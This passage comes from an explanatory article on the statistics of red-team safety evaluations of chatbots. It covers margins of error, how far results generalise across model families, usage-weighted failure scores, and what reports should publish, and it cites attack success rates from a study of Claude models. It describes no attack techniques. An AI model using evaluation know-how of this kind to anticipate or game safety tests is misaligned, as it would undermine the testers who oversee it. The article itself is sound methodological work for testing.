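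That is good evidence of an effect on these nine personas, as these judges scored them. It is weak evidence about other users, because the sample contains only nine independent cases, however long the conversations are. The judges may also have picked up clues about the conditions. Liu and colleagues removed the reminders and instructions from the transcripts, but a program could still identify the condition from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. The pilot compared safety policies, not model families, and a ranking would need many more personas.

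The two interventions scored almost the same, with a difference of 0.03 points and a range from −0.20 to 0.18. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two things are equivalent. To show equivalence, testers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then find that the whole range lies within that limit. If the invented campaign's limit were 5 points, its margin of 7.5 points would be too wide to call any two models equally safe.

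### From six models to three families

The Birch models average 21%, the Alder models 30.5% and the Cedar models 34.5%. Whether the data show that Birch is the safest family depends on what "Birch" means.

If it means the two Birch models tested, the evidence is fairly strong and is enough for a buyer choosing among the four models in the test. The Birch models' average is 13.5 points below Cedar's, and a realistic margin of error for these four models and this population of goals would be around 8 points.

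If it means Birch models in general, including versions that the testers didn't try, the relevant sample is two models per family. The two Cedar models are 19 points apart, the Alder models 7 and the Birch models 4. Together, these gaps imply that models from one family typically vary by about 8.4 points around their family's average. With just two models in each family, the standard error of the gap between two family averages is also 8.4 points. Three gaps give a poor estimate of the typical variation, so the testers have to multiply by 3.18 instead of 1.96:

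$$3.18 \times 8.4 \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

A difference of 13.5 points with a margin of 27 supports almost no claim about the families. Running more sessions with the same six models won't help, because the uncertainty comes from which models happened to be in the test.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a spread of this kind among three Claude models. It limited its direct comparison to the two kinds of attack that it had run at full scale on all its targets. The attack success rates for the three models were 2.72%, 5.76% and 8.19%, and the newest model had the highest. If only one of them had been tested, the rate reported for Claude could have differed by a factor of three depending on which model was chosen.

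Most developers have only a few current models, so testers could reasonably test them all and not try to generalise to a wider population of models. They would then treat the models as fixed effects in the regression and name them in the headline. The campaign can support the claim that "Birch Large and Birch Small failed less often than the two Cedar models", but not the stronger claim that "Birch is safer".

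### Turning the conditions into one score

The failure rates so far give every history the same weight. Nobody's users behave that way. The equal shares came from the design, which had to give each condition enough sessions. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) treats the probability of each condition as something the experimenter must choose, since some conditions are likelier than others. A model's score is then the average of its failure rates, with each condition weighted by its share of use. Here are the results for the two models compared earlier, with the four persona conditions weighted equally:

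| | No history | 10 neutral | 10 on-topic | 40 neutral | 40 on-topic | Weighted score: equal | Weighted score: help desk | Weighted score: companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Large | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 55% | 27% | 15.8% | 36% |
| Birch Large | 20% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 23% | 21% | 24.5% |
| Help desk's share of use | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | | | |
| Companion app's share of use | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% | | | |

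Alder Large is the better choice for the help desk, where most conversations are short, and Birch Large is better for the companion app. Equal weighting also ranks Birch Large first, but only because the designers included as many 40-turn histories as 10-turn ones. If they had left out the 40-turn conditions, Alder Large would have come first.

Weighting changes the margins too. The help desk's score rests mainly on the 60 sessions without a history. If the models disagree equally often under every history, the margin for the gap between them therefore grows from 7.5 to about 8.7 points. The help desk's 5.2-point gap is within that margin. The 25-point gap after 40 on-topic turns is much more secure. If the models disagreed on 21 of the 60 pairs with that history, the margin would be 14 points, or 18 after correcting for having picked the largest of five gaps.

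The testers should choose the headline weights before they see any results, and explain where the weights came from. Otherwise, anyone with a favourite model could find a plausible pattern of use that puts it first. It also helps to publish the point at which the order changes. If every session had either no history or 40 on-topic turns, Alder Large would have the lower failure rate until the long sessions made up 29% of the total. A reader who knows only that long sessions make up about a tenth of their own use could still choose between the models.

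### What to publish

| Item | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Planned comparisons | The estimand, main comparisons, weights, sample size and stopping rules, in a document dated before the first session; all other findings labelled as exploratory |
| Results by condition | Failures and sessions for every model under each history and persona, with the number of disagreements for each planned pair |
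| Uncertainty | The number of goals as well as sessions, margins that allow for shared goals, and a range for every rank |
| Judging | The judge's errors for each family, and results before and after correction |
| Exclusions | Lost or rerun sessions for each model, with reasons |
| Logs | Model, attacker and judge versions, settings, dates, running order, random seed and every change to the protocol |
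| Withheld material | What the testers held back, why, and who can inspect it |

Publishing the plan early also lets other people improve it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* posted its hypotheses and design before data collection and asked for comments. A red team can do this without revealing its goals by describing the topics and the number of goals in each.

Each model's rank should be reported with a range, because small choices can change it. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, was enough to change which model ranked first. For each pair of models, Miller recommends publishing the difference between their scores, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between the scores. Readers can't work out the correlation from two separate percentages.

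Lost sessions can also create a gap. If a technical fault ends one session in a block, the testers should rerun the whole block so the models stay matched. When they can't, they should calculate the score twice, counting the missing sessions first as failures and then as clean. If Alder Large loses 12 of its 300 sessions, its two scores will differ by 4 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between Alder Large and Birch Large.

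A red team's full records contain working attacks and harmful replies, so it can't publish everything. It can release the scores for every session, with a code number for each goal, which is enough for outsiders to repeat the statistical analysis. It can also release the harmless control sessions in full. Developers and a few trusted researchers can inspect the transcripts under an agreement and check a random sample of the judge's decisions. Before testing, the team can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its goal list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. An inspector who later sees the goals can then confirm that the team didn't change them after seeing the results.
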